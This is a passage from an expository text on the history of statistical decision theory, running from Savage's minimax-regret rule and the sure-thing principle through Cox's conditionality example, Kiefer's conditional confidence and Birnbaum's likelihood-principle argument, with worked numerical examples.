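Savage called the minimax rule "ultrapessimistic" when loss is defined as negative welfare, as in Wald's general theory. He objected, in a passage that Manski quotes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, that a person who follows the rule will in some cases act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence she collects.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gave the example of a person about to use a ladder when she realizes it may be dangerously defective. If she throws it away and buys a new one, her loss is 1 whether or not the old one was sound. If she uses it, her loss is −1 (a gain of 1) if it is sound and 10 if it is defective, because she is injured. Suppose she can have the ladder tested for free, and the test passes 91 per cent of sound ladders and 2 per cent of defective ones.

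| Rule | Loss if defective | Loss if sound | Regret if defective | Regret if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always throw away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always use | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Use only if it passes | 1.18 | −0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The largest loss is 1 if she always throws the ladder away and 1.18 if she trusts the test. If she minimises the maximum loss, she therefore throws away every ladder, including those that pass. A more accurate test would not change her choice as long as a defective ladder had any chance of passing, because trusting it would still give a loss above 1 when the ladder was defective. Her loss with a defective ladder is at least 1 whatever she does, and this unavoidable loss determines the maximum.

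Savage's remedy was to subtract from each loss the smallest loss possible in the same state, which gives the *regret* in the last two columns. If the ladder is defective, the best she could have done is to lose 1, so throwing it away has no regret. If it is sound, she could have gained 1 instead of losing 1, so throwing it away has a regret of 2. Trusting the test has a maximum regret of 0.18. No other rule has a maximum regret this low, because trusting the test has the same regret in both states and is the best rule for someone who thinks the two states equally likely.

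The health planner's problem has the same structure. The standard treatment cures 50 patients in 100 in both states, while following the trial cures only 47 on average in the bad state. A planner who maximises the minimum number of cures will therefore never adopt the innovation, however well the trial goes. Her maximum regret is 20 cures if she always keeps the standard treatment, 10 if she always adopts the innovation and 4 if she follows the trial.

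Savage at first thought the idea of regret was Wald's. In the problems that Wald treated as typical, including the two-state example with losses of 0 and 1, the best action in every state has a loss of zero, so loss and regret are the same. But Wald, who was tentatively sympathetic to the new version, told him it was Savage's own invention. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he thought it too emotional and because it wrongly suggested that the person would eventually find out what she had missed.

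Savage defended the minimax-regret rule only for cases in which the maximum regret is small, as it often is when good evidence is cheap. Someone who uses the rule can then tell a friend with a tip the most she could lose by ignoring it, while following the tip may have a much larger maximum regret. Where there is no evidence to collect, the rule can be silly. Savage imagined someone offering to bet, at even money, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Accepting and declining have the same maximum regret, so under the rule one tosses a fair coin to decide, although Savage expected his readers to regard a bet against obsolescence as very sound.

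### How regret depends on the other options

Regret compares each action with the best one available in the same state, so a new action can change the regret of the others. Suppose the health planner must choose one treatment for everybody without a trial. Her maximum regret is 20 if she keeps the standard treatment and 10 if she adopts the innovation, so she adopts it. Now suppose she learns of a third treatment, which cures 10 patients in 100 in the good state and 65 in 100 in the bad state.

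| Treatment | Cures, good state | Cures, bad state | Maximum regret, two options | Maximum regret, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Innovation | 70 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 65 | – | 60 |

The third treatment raises the best possible result in the bad state from 50 cures to 65, which adds 15 to the regret of each original treatment in that state. She now prefers the standard treatment to the innovation, although neither has changed and she would not use the third. The effect remains if she can pick a treatment at random. Adding the third treatment lowers her best probability of adopting the innovation from 2/3 to 1/6, even though she still never uses the third.

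The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage compared the planner to a customer who tells the butcher that, since the butcher has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. Savage conceded that such a rule could not be claimed to select the *best* act, but replied that nobody had made that claim. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for cases in which people cannot say what is best.

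Savage found the effect less strange in a group's decisions. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck when it hears that goose is available, because the new option changes what some members would be giving up. His 1951 review had already defended minimax as a principle for groups whose members disagree about probabilities. As Giocoli explains, each member estimates the loss from each act, and the group picks the act whose largest estimated loss is smallest, so as to go against anyone's opinion as little as possible.

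Manski instead replies to Chernoff that a planner should care about how breaking the axiom affects welfare, and he points out that a minimax-regret choice is always admissible when it is unique. The planner's choice is admissible in this way both before and after she hears of the third treatment. Manski's reply does not answer a critic who wants a fixed ranking of the two original treatments, because minimax regret cannot supply one.

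### The sure-thing principle

Minimising the maximum loss does give a fixed ranking, but Savage rejected that criterion for another reason, which he explained with an example. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. He concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage called this reasoning the *sure-thing principle*, and thought that people accept few other principles of decision as readily.

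The principle refers to what a person would prefer if she knew something, but Savage wanted a postulate about preferences she already has. He considered two acts that have the same consequences whenever an event B does not occur. His postulate requires that her ranking of the two acts depend only on their consequences if B occurs. Changing the consequences outside B in the same way for both acts must therefore leave her ranking unchanged.

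Minimax loss violates this postulate. Suppose one act gives a loss of 3 if B occurs and another gives a loss of 2. If both give a loss of 5 when B does not occur, they have the same maximum loss, so they rank equally. If both give no loss when B does not occur, the second act ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on consequences that the two acts share.

Savage used the postulate to connect plans with later choices. Suppose a person will learn whether B has occurred and must then choose act f or act g. She has four plans: f in both cases, g in both cases, f only if B occurs, and g only if B occurs. Suppose also that she prefers g to f *given B*, meaning that when two plans differ only in what she does if B occurs, she prefers the one that chooses g. Then g is the right response to B whatever she plans to do if B does not occur, so she can choose it without settling the rest of her plan.

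The argument relies on an assumption about time, because the postulate concerns the preferences a person holds before she learns anything, but she chooses afterwards. Savage thought that, on any reasonable interpretation, a person who knows that B has occurred does not care what an act would have brought about outside B. Someone who still cares about those consequences could satisfy the postulate when she plans and later depart from her plan.

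Savage meant people to use the postulates to check their own decisions, and he tested them on himself with a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais. Option 1 is $500,000 for certain. Option 2 gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. Option 3 gives $500,000 with probability 0.11, and option 4 gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10. Like many people, Savage at first preferred option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3.

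He then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 under both of the first two options and nothing under both of the others, so they cannot affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 on all eleven and $2,500,000 on ten of them. Savage preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his preference between options 3 and 4. He felt that he had corrected an error, although he accepted that anyone who kept the original preferences after careful thought would have to abandon or modify the principle.

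Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates acts as if she had a single prior and maximised her average welfare, which he called *expected utility*.

### From a defence of Wald's methods to a case against them

Savage wrote his book to justify the statistical methods of his day, not to replace them. The first seven chapters develop the theory of subjective probability and expected utility. In the rest, he hoped to show that the methods of Fisher, Neyman and Wald made sense for someone with subjective probabilities. According to Giocoli's reconstruction, Savage planned to reinterpret minimax as a compromise between people with different priors, use it to justify the standard techniques, and then replace minimax with expected utility wherever a person's probabilities were definite enough.

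The plan partly worked for estimates of a single value. It failed for confidence intervals, because a person who has to act on one value has no use for a range around it. Savage wrote that the range could at most satisfy her "idle curiosity". He also used subjective probability to explain why the minimax estimate of a proportion looks unattractive in large samples. With 100,000 observations, anyone who puts the probability that the proportion lies between 0.4 and 0.6 below 0.84 should prefer the usual estimate.

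In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1958), a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Savage described minimax theory as an attempt to remove almost every judgement from statistics except judgements of value. He thought few people would claim more for it than "the formal appearance of success". By 1961, according to Giocoli, he was calling it "an acknowledged failure". In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book he wrote that only Freud could explain how the promise to justify the standard methods had survived so many revisions. He listed minimax rules among the methods that lacked a sound basis.

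Savage kept Wald's idea of admissibility, and came to think that studying it carefully leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities because of Wald's complete class theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. A Bayesian will say that anyone who picks such a rule should ask whether she believes the matching prior. But she can accept the theorem without asking this, and Wald treated such priors as mathematical tools.

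### Normal form and extensive form

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed a Bayesian approach at Harvard Business School independently of Savage. Raiffa came from game theory and operations research. Schlaifer had trained as a historian before the school assigned him to teach statistics, and he found that the standard textbooks did not address a manager's main problem of how to make decisions under uncertainty. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published 1961) begins with two ways of analysing a decision that will follow an experiment.

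In the *normal form*, the decision maker compares whole rules by their average risk, as in Wald's theory. In the *extensive form*, she draws a tree that branches first by the result of the experiment, then by her action and finally by the state. She works backwards from the ends of the branches. For each possible result, she updates her prior and picks the action with the lowest average loss. Her picks for all the results together make up a rule. Both names come from game theory, where the extensive form of a game is a tree of moves and the normal form is a table of complete strategies.

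Savage had already used the extensive form, though not the name, in his 1954 book. In his example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes whose quality is poor, fair or excellent. Before she decides, she can make an observation with five possible outcomes, for instance by tasting a few grapes. With four amounts and five outcomes, she has 4⁵, or 1,024, rules to compare in the normal form. In the extensive form, she needs only 20 calculations to find the average welfare of each amount after each outcome, and then she picks the best amount for each outcome. As the signs of quality improve, the best purchases are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 pounds.

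The tree also shows the value of the observation. Without it, her best choice is 1 pound, with an average welfare of 1. The observation raises that average to 161/128, or about 1.26, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.26 in welfare to make it. For a Bayesian, free information can never lower this average, because she can always ignore it. Savage acknowledged that a sick person might reasonably refuse to learn whether his illness was fatal, but he interpreted such cases as ones in which the information is not free, because learning it causes distress.

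### Minimising average risk one sample at a time

The two forms give the same answer because average risk is a sum with a separate part for each sample. Write P(x | s) for the probability of sample x in state s, and Σ for a sum. A rule's average risk is

r(π, d) = Σ over s of π(s) × [Σ over x of P(x | s) × L(s, d(x))].

This expression goes through the states and, within each state, through the samples. Reversing the order of the two sums leaves the total unchanged:

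r(π, d) = Σ over x of [Σ over s of π(s) × P(x | s) × L(s, d(x))].

Now there is one bracket for each sample. The bracket for a sample x depends on the action d(x), but not on what the rule does with any other sample. The decision maker can therefore minimize the total by minimizing each bracket separately.

By Bayes's theorem, this is also the choice she would make after seeing the data. The product π(s) × P(x | s) equals m(x) × π(s | x), where m(x) is the total probability of the sample and π(s | x) is the posterior probability of the state. Each bracket is therefore m(x) times the posterior average loss of the action d(x). If m(x) is positive, it does not affect which action is best.

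In the two-state example, suppose the prior gives each state a probability of 1/2. Each entry below shows how much taking an action after a given signal adds to the average risk.

| Signal | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A rule takes one entry from each row, and its average risk is the sum of those entries. In the normal form, the decision maker computes this sum for all four rules and gets 0.20 for "follow", 0.50 for "always 0", 0.50 for "always 1" and 0.80 for "defy", so she chooses "follow". In the extensive form, she takes the smaller entry in each row, which also gives "follow".

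Savage's distinction between loss and regret makes no difference to a Bayesian's ranking of rules. In each state, regret subtracts the same amount from the loss of every rule, so it lowers every rule's average loss equally. For the same reason, a Bayesian's ranking of two rules cannot change when a third becomes available.

### The conditions for agreement

The proof assumes that the decision maker has a single prior and updates it by Bayes's theorem when the data arrive. It also assumes that she can combine any action after one sample with any action after another. Manski points to studies of treatment choice in which the planner can choose only from a restricted set of rules, so the best rule in the set need not prescribe the best action after each sample.

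A limit on type I errors is a restriction of this kind. With equal priors in the two-state example, the probability of state 1 after signal 1 is 0.75, so an unrestricted Bayesian always takes action 1 after that signal. If a regulator limits type I errors to 5 per cent, the Bayesian can take action 1 only one in six times that signal 1 appears. The limit applies to the rule as a whole, and someone who considers only which action to take after signal 1 has no reason to comply with it.

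With infinitely many states or samples, the sums may become integrals, and their order can't always be reversed. Fubini's theorem allows the reversal if the losses are bounded and the prior's probabilities add up to 1.

The agreement does not cover samples to which the prior gives probability zero. Such a sample has m(x) = 0, so its bracket is zero whatever action the rule assigns to it. Savage noted that the choice then makes no difference to the planner. But if the sample occurs, she still needs an action, and Bayes's theorem gives her 0 divided by 0. Suppose she is certain of state 0 and believes that the signal is always correct in that state. If she then sees signal 1, she cannot use her prior to choose an action. When the data are continuous, every exact value has probability zero, and agreement is guaranteed only outside some set of samples whose total probability is zero.

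### Why the same argument fails for minimax

A minimax decision maker also starts from a sum over samples, but she takes the maximum over states after adding up:

largest risk = the maximum over s of [Σ over x of P(x | s) × L(s, d(x))].

She cannot reverse the order of the maximum and the sum. When she judges the whole rule, she must use one worst state for all the samples, but if she waits for the data, she can pick a different worst state after each sample. The sum of the separate maximums is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, and usually larger.

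The best response to one signal therefore depends on what the rule does after the other. The minimax plan for the two-state example takes action 0 after signal 0, and takes action 1 with probability 5/6 after signal 1. Its response to signal 1 adds 0.25 to the risk in state 0 and 0.15 to the risk in state 1. Its response to signal 0 adds another 0.10 in state 1, so the total risk is 0.25 in each state. If the decision maker had to take action 1 after signal 0, the best probability of taking action 1 after signal 1 would fall from 5/6 to 1/6. A change to one row of the table could not affect a Bayesian's choice in the other.

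Now suppose she has made no plan and sees a signal. She has no prior to update, and both signals are possible in both states, so she can't rule out either state. Action 0 has a loss of 1 if the state is 1, and action 1 has a loss of 1 if the state is 0. To make her largest expected loss as small as possible, she tosses a fair coin whichever signal she sees. Her risk is 1/2 in each state, compared with 1/4 under the plan. Following the signal would also have been better in both states, with risks of 0.3 and 0.1. A more accurate signal would not help her unless it ruled out a state.

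No single prior can justify tossing a coin after both signals, because a Bayesian is indifferent between the actions after signal 1 only if her prior probability for state 1 is 1/4, and after signal 0 only if it is 7/8. A person who looks for the worst case after each signal acts as if an opponent could change the prior after seeing the data. In Wald's game, nature chooses the probabilities of the states before the signal and cannot change them afterward.

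Replacing loss with regret does not solve the problem. In the ladder example, trusting the test has a maximum regret of 0.18. If the person waits for the result and then treats both states as still possible, she balances a regret of 9 from using a defective ladder against a regret of 2 from throwing away a sound one. She then uses the ladder with probability 2/11 whether it passed or failed, and her expected regret is about 1.64 in either state. Under regret, she uses the test when she plans ahead but ignores it when she applies the same criterion after the result.

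A guessing game in Savage's book raises the same difficulty, although he used it to illustrate the minimax-regret rule, not to discuss timing. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. She can pay 1 to inspect one coin. If she does not inspect, her best option is to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected regret of 4. The best plan is to inspect a coin at random and guess that the odd one is of the other kind. She is then wrong one time in three in either case, so her expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67.

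Suppose she follows this plan and sees that coin 1 is a penny. Her plan tells her to guess that the odd coin is a dime, but coin 1 could itself be the odd one. Savage observed that a player who knows only that a particular coin is a penny cannot guarantee an expected regret below 5, including the fee, and can guarantee 5 only by tossing a fair coin. A player who expects to reason this way after the inspection should save the fee and toss a fair coin at once, for a regret of 4, even though the plan she would abandon has a regret of only 3.67.

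## The dispute over data that could have occurred but did not, 1955 to 1990

A rule's risk is its average loss over all the samples that could occur, including those the decision maker never sees. A Bayesian with a single prior can ignore the unseen samples once she has her data, but a statistician who relies on error rates or worst-case risk cannot. From the mid-1950s, critics argued that this was a fault in the methods of Neyman, Pearson and Wald, because a result that never occurred should not affect the conclusions drawn from the result that did.

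### Fisher's attack and Neyman's reply

Ronald Fisher had invented many of the methods that experimental scientists used. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he complained that other statisticians had reinterpreted significance tests as acceptance procedures, like those used for batches of goods, that led to "decisions" in Wald's sense. He blamed the phrases "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind" and "inductive behavior", which he thought often misled mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences.

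Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, answered Fisher point by point. Fisher had objected that nobody can calculate the frequency of type II errors from the tested hypothesis alone. Neyman agreed, and said this was why a tester must also list the alternatives. He then turned to Fisher's own field trials of fertilisers. Fisher's school had recommended using three or fewer repetitions and, if a test found no significant interaction between two fertilisers, proceeding as if there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three repetitions, type II errors could make entirely misleading results far more frequent than the significance level suggested.

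Fisher had also claimed that Wald's book barely mentioned the design of experiments. Neyman found "experiment" and related words on 58 of its 167 pages. He compared Fisher to a tactician, who plans a single experiment, and Wald to a strategist, who plans a sequence and decides after each stage whether to continue.

Fisher and Neyman disagreed most deeply about what happens to a probability once the data are in. Suppose a formula gives an interval that contains the true mean in 95 per cent of samples, and for the sample at hand the interval runs from 92.99 to 93.01. Fisher thought he could logically substitute these numbers and say that the mean lies between them with probability 95 per cent. Neyman replied that the number of heads in two fair coin tosses equals 1 with probability 1/2, but someone who has just seen two heads and substitutes that number gets the statement that 2 equals 1 with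 probability 1/2. He thought the 95 per cent described the rule, not the interval from 92.99 to 93.01, and he offered no other number for that interval.

The phrase "repeated sampling" also caused confusion about what the rule guarantees. Lawrence Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, stresses that Neyman and Pearson never assumed a long series of problems with the same true state. He cites a 1934 paper on intervals for a proportion, in which a statistician meets true values of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 with unequal frequencies. Her 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value 96.76 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore holds for someone who faces a different problem each time.

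Egon Pearson joined the reply, writing that the "original heresy" had been his own and owed nothing to Russian five-year plans. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson valued tests because they control the probability of error, and that critics have mostly attacked a cruder picture of tests as routines for accepting and rejecting. The encyclopedia entry *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)* notes that Fisher sometimes held that samples which did not occur are irrelevant, yet also judged methods by how their results vary from sample to sample. Savage (1976), in *On Rereading R. A. Fisher*, admits he had suspected Fisher of adopting some views simply to avoid agreeing with his opponents. After rereading him, Savage concluded that the views had developed steadily and coherently.

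### A coin that chooses the instrument

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), David Cox distinguished inferences from decisions. An inference is a statement about the unknown facts, based on the data, with a measure of its uncertainty. A decision also requires losses, a list of possible actions and prior information, and Cox thought it irrational to act without considering all of these. But people often disagree about losses and priors, so he thought it useful to settle first what we can conclude from the data.

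In Cox's best-known example, which is about inference, a fair coin determines whether a measurement comes from an imprecise source or a precise one, and the statistician knows which. Cox described the sources as two populations, but later writers usually call them two instruments. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 10 for the imprecise instrument and 1 for the precise one, and the true value is either 0 or 10. The statistician wants to test the hypothesis that it is 0 with a type I error rate of 5 per cent. She sets a limit for each instrument and rejects the hypothesis when the reading is above it. She can set the two limits in two ways.

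| Test | Limit, imprecise | Limit, precise | Type I error, imprecise | Type I error, precise | Type II error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 16.4 | 1.64 | 5% | 5% | 37% |
| Unconditional | 12.8 | 5 | 10% | almost 0 | 31% |

The conditional test has a 5 per cent type I error rate for each instrument, while the unconditional test has that rate only on average over the coin toss. With the precise instrument, even a strict limit separates 0 from 10 almost perfectly, so the unconditional test can allow more type I errors with the imprecise instrument and lower the average type II error rate.

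Cox accepted the unconditional test for someone who wants a rule with given long-run properties, although he doubted that these were sensible properties to want. He called it "surely no good" for someone who asks "what we can learn from the data that we have". Under this test, a statistician who used the imprecise instrument would treat her result as more significant than usual because she might have used a better one. Cox concluded that she should judge her result only against possible samples that resemble hers in every respect that does not bear on the unknown value. The coin toss result is an *ancillary statistic*, a part of the data whose probabilities are the same in every state, and he advised treating it as fixed.

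The unconditional test still prescribes sensible actions if 0 and 10 really are the only possible values. Suppose the precise instrument reads 3. Under the conditional test she rejects 0, although the reading is three standard deviations from 0 and seven from 10, and is about 485 million times as probable if the true value is 0. A Bayesian whose prior and losses lead her to choose 10 only when the data are at least 2.2 times as probable under 10 as under 0 would set limits of 12.9 for the imprecise instrument and 5.1 for the precise one. These are almost the same as in the unconditional test, and she finds them without considering the instrument she did not use. Cox's example is thus an objection to using 5 per cent as a measure of the evidence, but it does not show that a decision maker should act differently.

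### Right 75 per cent of the time

In Cox's example a physical coin toss separates the two cases, but Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give an example in which the data do. Each of two independent readings is either 1 above or 1 below an unknown value θ, with equal probability. If the readings differ, the statistician reports their average. If they agree, she reports the common reading minus 1. The four possible pairs of readings are equally likely.

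| First reading | Second reading | Her report | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ + 1 | θ + 1 | θ | yes |
| θ + 1 | θ − 1 | θ | yes |
| θ − 1 | θ + 1 | θ | yes |
| θ − 1 | θ − 1 | θ − 2 | no |

She is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever θ is. But if the readings are 19 and 21, θ must be 20, and she knows her report is correct. If both are 21, θ is either 20 or 22, and in such cases her method is right half the time. Berger and Wolpert accept that the 75 per cent figure is technically correct, but think it "rather silly" to report it when she can see whether the true figure is 100 or 50.

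They call the 75 per cent a pre-experimental measure of accuracy, and the 100 or 50 per cent a post-experimental one. Statisticians also call these *initial precision*, how accurate a procedure is on average before the data are seen, and *final precision*, how accurate its result is given the data observed. Initial precision helps in choosing between procedures or deciding how many readings to take. Someone who already has both readings and must say how far to trust her report needs final precision.

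Wald's theory does allow her to act on the difference. Suppose a wrong report carries a loss of 1 and she can buy a third reading. If the first two differ, the third is worth nothing. If they agree, the third has an even chance of differing from them and revealing θ, so it lowers her probability of error from 1/2 to 1/4 and is worth up to 0.25. The rule "buy a third reading only if the first two agree" is an ordinary decision function that she could have chosen in advance. But its risk is again a single number for each state, which does not measure how sure she should be after seeing her particular readings.

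### Kiefer's compromise

In the 1970s the statistician Jack Kiefer tried to report final precision without giving up long-run frequencies. In his method of *conditional confidence*, the statistician divides the possible samples into groups before the experiment. Afterwards she reports how often her procedure is right for samples in the same group as the one she observed. If the groups are "readings differ" and "readings agree", she reports 100 per cent when the readings differ and 50 per cent when they agree, and each figure is a true frequency. Because she has to fix the groups beforehand, she cannot wait for the data and then report whichever is higher, the group's figure or the overall one.

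Berger and Wolpert apply the method to a test. A single measurement x is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is either −1 or 1. A tester who chooses 1 when x is above 0 has an error rate of 2.28 per cent in both states. She would report this figure for x = 0.01, which hardly favours either mean, and also for x = 1, which is four standard deviations from −1. If she instead groups each value with its mirror image, so that 0.1 goes with −0.1, her conditional error rate is

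1 / (1 + e^(8|x|)).

This is close to 1/2 when x is near 0, about 0.31 at x = 0.1 and about 0.0003 at x = 1. It is also the probability that a Bayesian with equal priors would give to the mean she rejects.

Kiefer's second method, *estimated confidence*, does not use the groups. The statistician attaches a level of confidence to each possible sample, and in every state the average of these levels must not exceed the frequency with which she is right.

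Both methods leave a great deal to her judgement. Kiefer left the choice of groups to the user, with some guidelines. In some problems no choice works, as in this case from Berger and Wolpert with two hypotheses and three possible results.

| Hypothesis | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.0051 | 0.9849 | 0.01 |

The tester chooses B after result 1 or 2 and A after result 3, and her error rate is 1 per cent under either hypothesis. Result 1 is almost equally probable under both, so an error rate of 1 per cent greatly overstates the strength of that evidence. Calculating error rates within groups of results does not solve the problem, because dividing three results into two groups leaves one alone, and her error rate within that group is either 0 or 1. Berger and Wolpert consider her choices sensible if she has to act, and object only to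 her reporting a 1 per cent error rate after result 1.

They also object more generally to partial conditioning. If the statistician should take account of the group her sample fell in, it is hard to see why she should ignore which sample it was.

### Nine heads and three tails

A student tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. Two scientists want to know whether the coin favours heads, and each computes a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the coin is fair. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, imagines that both scientists watched her toss the coin and at the same moment told her to stop.

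The first scientist had planned on 12 tosses. For him, the results at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073.

The second had planned to continue until the third tail. For her, the results at least as extreme are those with nine or more heads before the third tail, which means at most two tails in the first 11 tosses:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.033.

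(Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338, but the exact value is 0.0327.) At the usual 5 per cent significance level, only the second scientist can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The two scientists saw the same tosses and differ only in what they would have done if the tosses had come out differently.

If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. This probability, treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is the *likelihood function*. The two functions have the same shape because the first is always four times the second. According to the *likelihood principle*, they therefore provide the same evidence about θ, regardless of the reasons for stopping.

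A Bayesian whose prior does not depend on the plan follows the principle automatically, because the factors of 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes's theorem. With a uniform prior for θ, she gets a probability of 0.046 that θ is below one half under either scientist's plan. Some Bayesians break the principle, however. Harold Jeffreys recommended standard priors for people without prior information, and his priors for these two plans differ.

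### Birnbaum's argument and its critics

Bayesians already had a reason to accept the likelihood principle, but in 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued for it without using priors. He started from two ideas that most statisticians of the time accepted. The *conditionality principle* generalises Cox's example: if a coin toss picks one of two experiments, the evidence is the same as if the statistician had just performed the chosen one. Under the *sufficiency principle*, two samples with the same sufficient summary provide the same evidence. A summary is *sufficient* if, once it is known, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities in every state.

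The two plans for tossing the coin show how the argument works. Suppose a separate fair coin chooses between them.

1. Nine heads and three tails can now arise under either plan. Whatever θ is, the result is four times as probable under the first plan as under the second. Someone who hears only that it occurred should therefore put the probability of the first plan at 4/5, and learning which plan it was tells her nothing more about θ.
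2. A summary that omits the plan for this one result is therefore sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, the result provides the same evidence whichever plan the coin picked.
3. By the conditionality principle, the evidence after the coin has picked a plan is the same as if nobody had tossed it.
4. Nine heads and three tails therefore provide the same evidence under the first plan, performed by itself, as under the second.

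The same steps work for any two experiments whose results have proportional likelihood functions. The argument shocked many statisticians because it appeared to show that anyone who accepted two familiar principles had to give up p-values and error rates as measures of evidence. Savage said he came to take Bayesian statistics seriously only through the likelihood principle.

Several critics tried to weaken one of the premises. James Durbin proposed in 1970 that a statistician should condition only on features that remain in the shortest sufficient summary. The plan is dropped from that summary in step 2, so she could not condition on it in step 3. Berger and Wolpert reply with an example in which a coin toss decides whether a sample goes to a laboratory in New York or one in California, and it goes to California. Under Durbin's restriction, whether to disregard New York would depend on whether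 that laboratory, which never received the sample, could have produced a result with a likelihood proportional to that of the California result. John Kalbfleisch proposed instead that the sufficiency principle should not apply to experiments that begin with a random choice of experiment. The objection to his proposal is that nobody can draw a clear line between such experiments and others.

Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting the principle. Neyman objected to the whole enterprise, complaining in his 1962 survey, written for a meeting where Birnbaum also presented a paper, that people who invent new measures of confidence never say what verifiable consequences follow from adopting them or declining to. A committed follower of Neyman can reject the conditionality principle by arguing that only a procedure's performance has a clear meaning. Berger and Wolpert consider this position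 logically viable but scientifically unattractive.

Mayo disputes the logic of the proof. *You Should Be Binge Reading the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2018) traces her objection from a counterexample in 2010 to a fuller argument in 2014. A frequentist measures evidence with probabilities over possible samples, so she must specify which samples she means. In step 2 the frequentist averages over the coin toss, which gives a p-value of 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033. In step 3 she must not average over it. Mayo argues that no single reading of "evidence" makes both steps true for a frequentist. In a passage that *Don't Birnbaumize that Experiment my Friend* (2012) reproduces, Cox and Mayo reject as a "false dilemma" the claim that a statistician must either refuse to condition on Cox's coin or accept the likelihood principle. Philosophers still disagree about whether her objection defeats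 the proof.

### Sampling until the result is significant

Frequentists have a powerful example against the view that stopping rules are irrelevant to the evidence. *U-Phil Blogging the Likelihood Principle New Summary* (2012) describes an experimenter who tests whether a mean is zero and keeps sampling until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5 per cent limit. She first reaches it after 169 observations. Under the likelihood principle, her result provides the same evidence as an identical result from a colleague who planned on 169 observations from the start. But the colleague had a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, while the experimenter was certain to reject it given enough time.

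A Bayesian can answer that the result was weak evidence in both cases. Suppose she gives a mean of exactly zero a prior probability of 1/2, and otherwise expects the mean to be normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation as a single observation. After either experiment, her probability for zero is about 0.66, so the "significant" result has made her more confident that the mean is zero. An experimenter also cannot easily mislead her by choosing when to stop, because if the mean is zero, the chance that the evidence will ever favour her alternative by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. This protection depends on her giving exactly zero a positive prior probability. If she instead spread her prior smoothly over all values, an experimenter who kept sampling would be sure to reach a point where zero lay outside her central 95 per cent range.

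Berger objects that frequentist practice makes conclusions depend on plans that nobody carried out. In his example, a scientist has 100 observations whose average is 2 standard errors from zero. A statistician asks what he would have done if the result had not been significant, and he says he would have taken another 100. Allowing for two chances to reject raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.18 standard errors, so his result falls short and he must collect the second batch. The average is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is above the new threshold. But he adds that he would have continued again if his grant were renewed, and the statistician tells him to wait for news of the grant.

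The two examples apply to different tasks. A journal or regulator that sets a standard for many experimenters is choosing a rule, and when those experimenters stop collecting data affects how often the rule will mislead it. A reader with one set of data wants to know what the data indicate about the mean.

### What the likelihood principle leaves to the planner

Berger and Wolpert apply the likelihood principle only to evidence from data already observed. They compare two experiments on the same pair of hypotheses. In the first, result 1 has probability 0.90 under A and 0.09 under B. In the second, it has probability 0.26 under A and 0.026 under B. Result 1 favours A by ten to one in both, so once observed it should lead to the same conclusion about A and B. But a tester who chooses A only after result 1 will be wrong 10 per cent of the time if A is true and 9 per cent if B is true in the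 first experiment, compared with 74 and 2.6 per cent in the second. Someone deciding which experiment to pay for therefore has good reason to prefer the first, and the likelihood principle allows this.

A decision can also depend on facts that are not evidence about the state. In another of their examples, an instrument shows after each reading whether it will work next time. Learning that it has broken provides no information about the quantity it measured, but does determine whether to take another reading. They also exempt cases in which a law or contract makes a procedure's long-run performance what matters, as can happen with sampling inspection or a diagnostic test.

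### Brown's ancillarity paradox

Cox advised treating an ancillary statistic as fixed. In 1990 Brown published a paradox in which a decision maker who follows this advice chooses an inadmissible rule.

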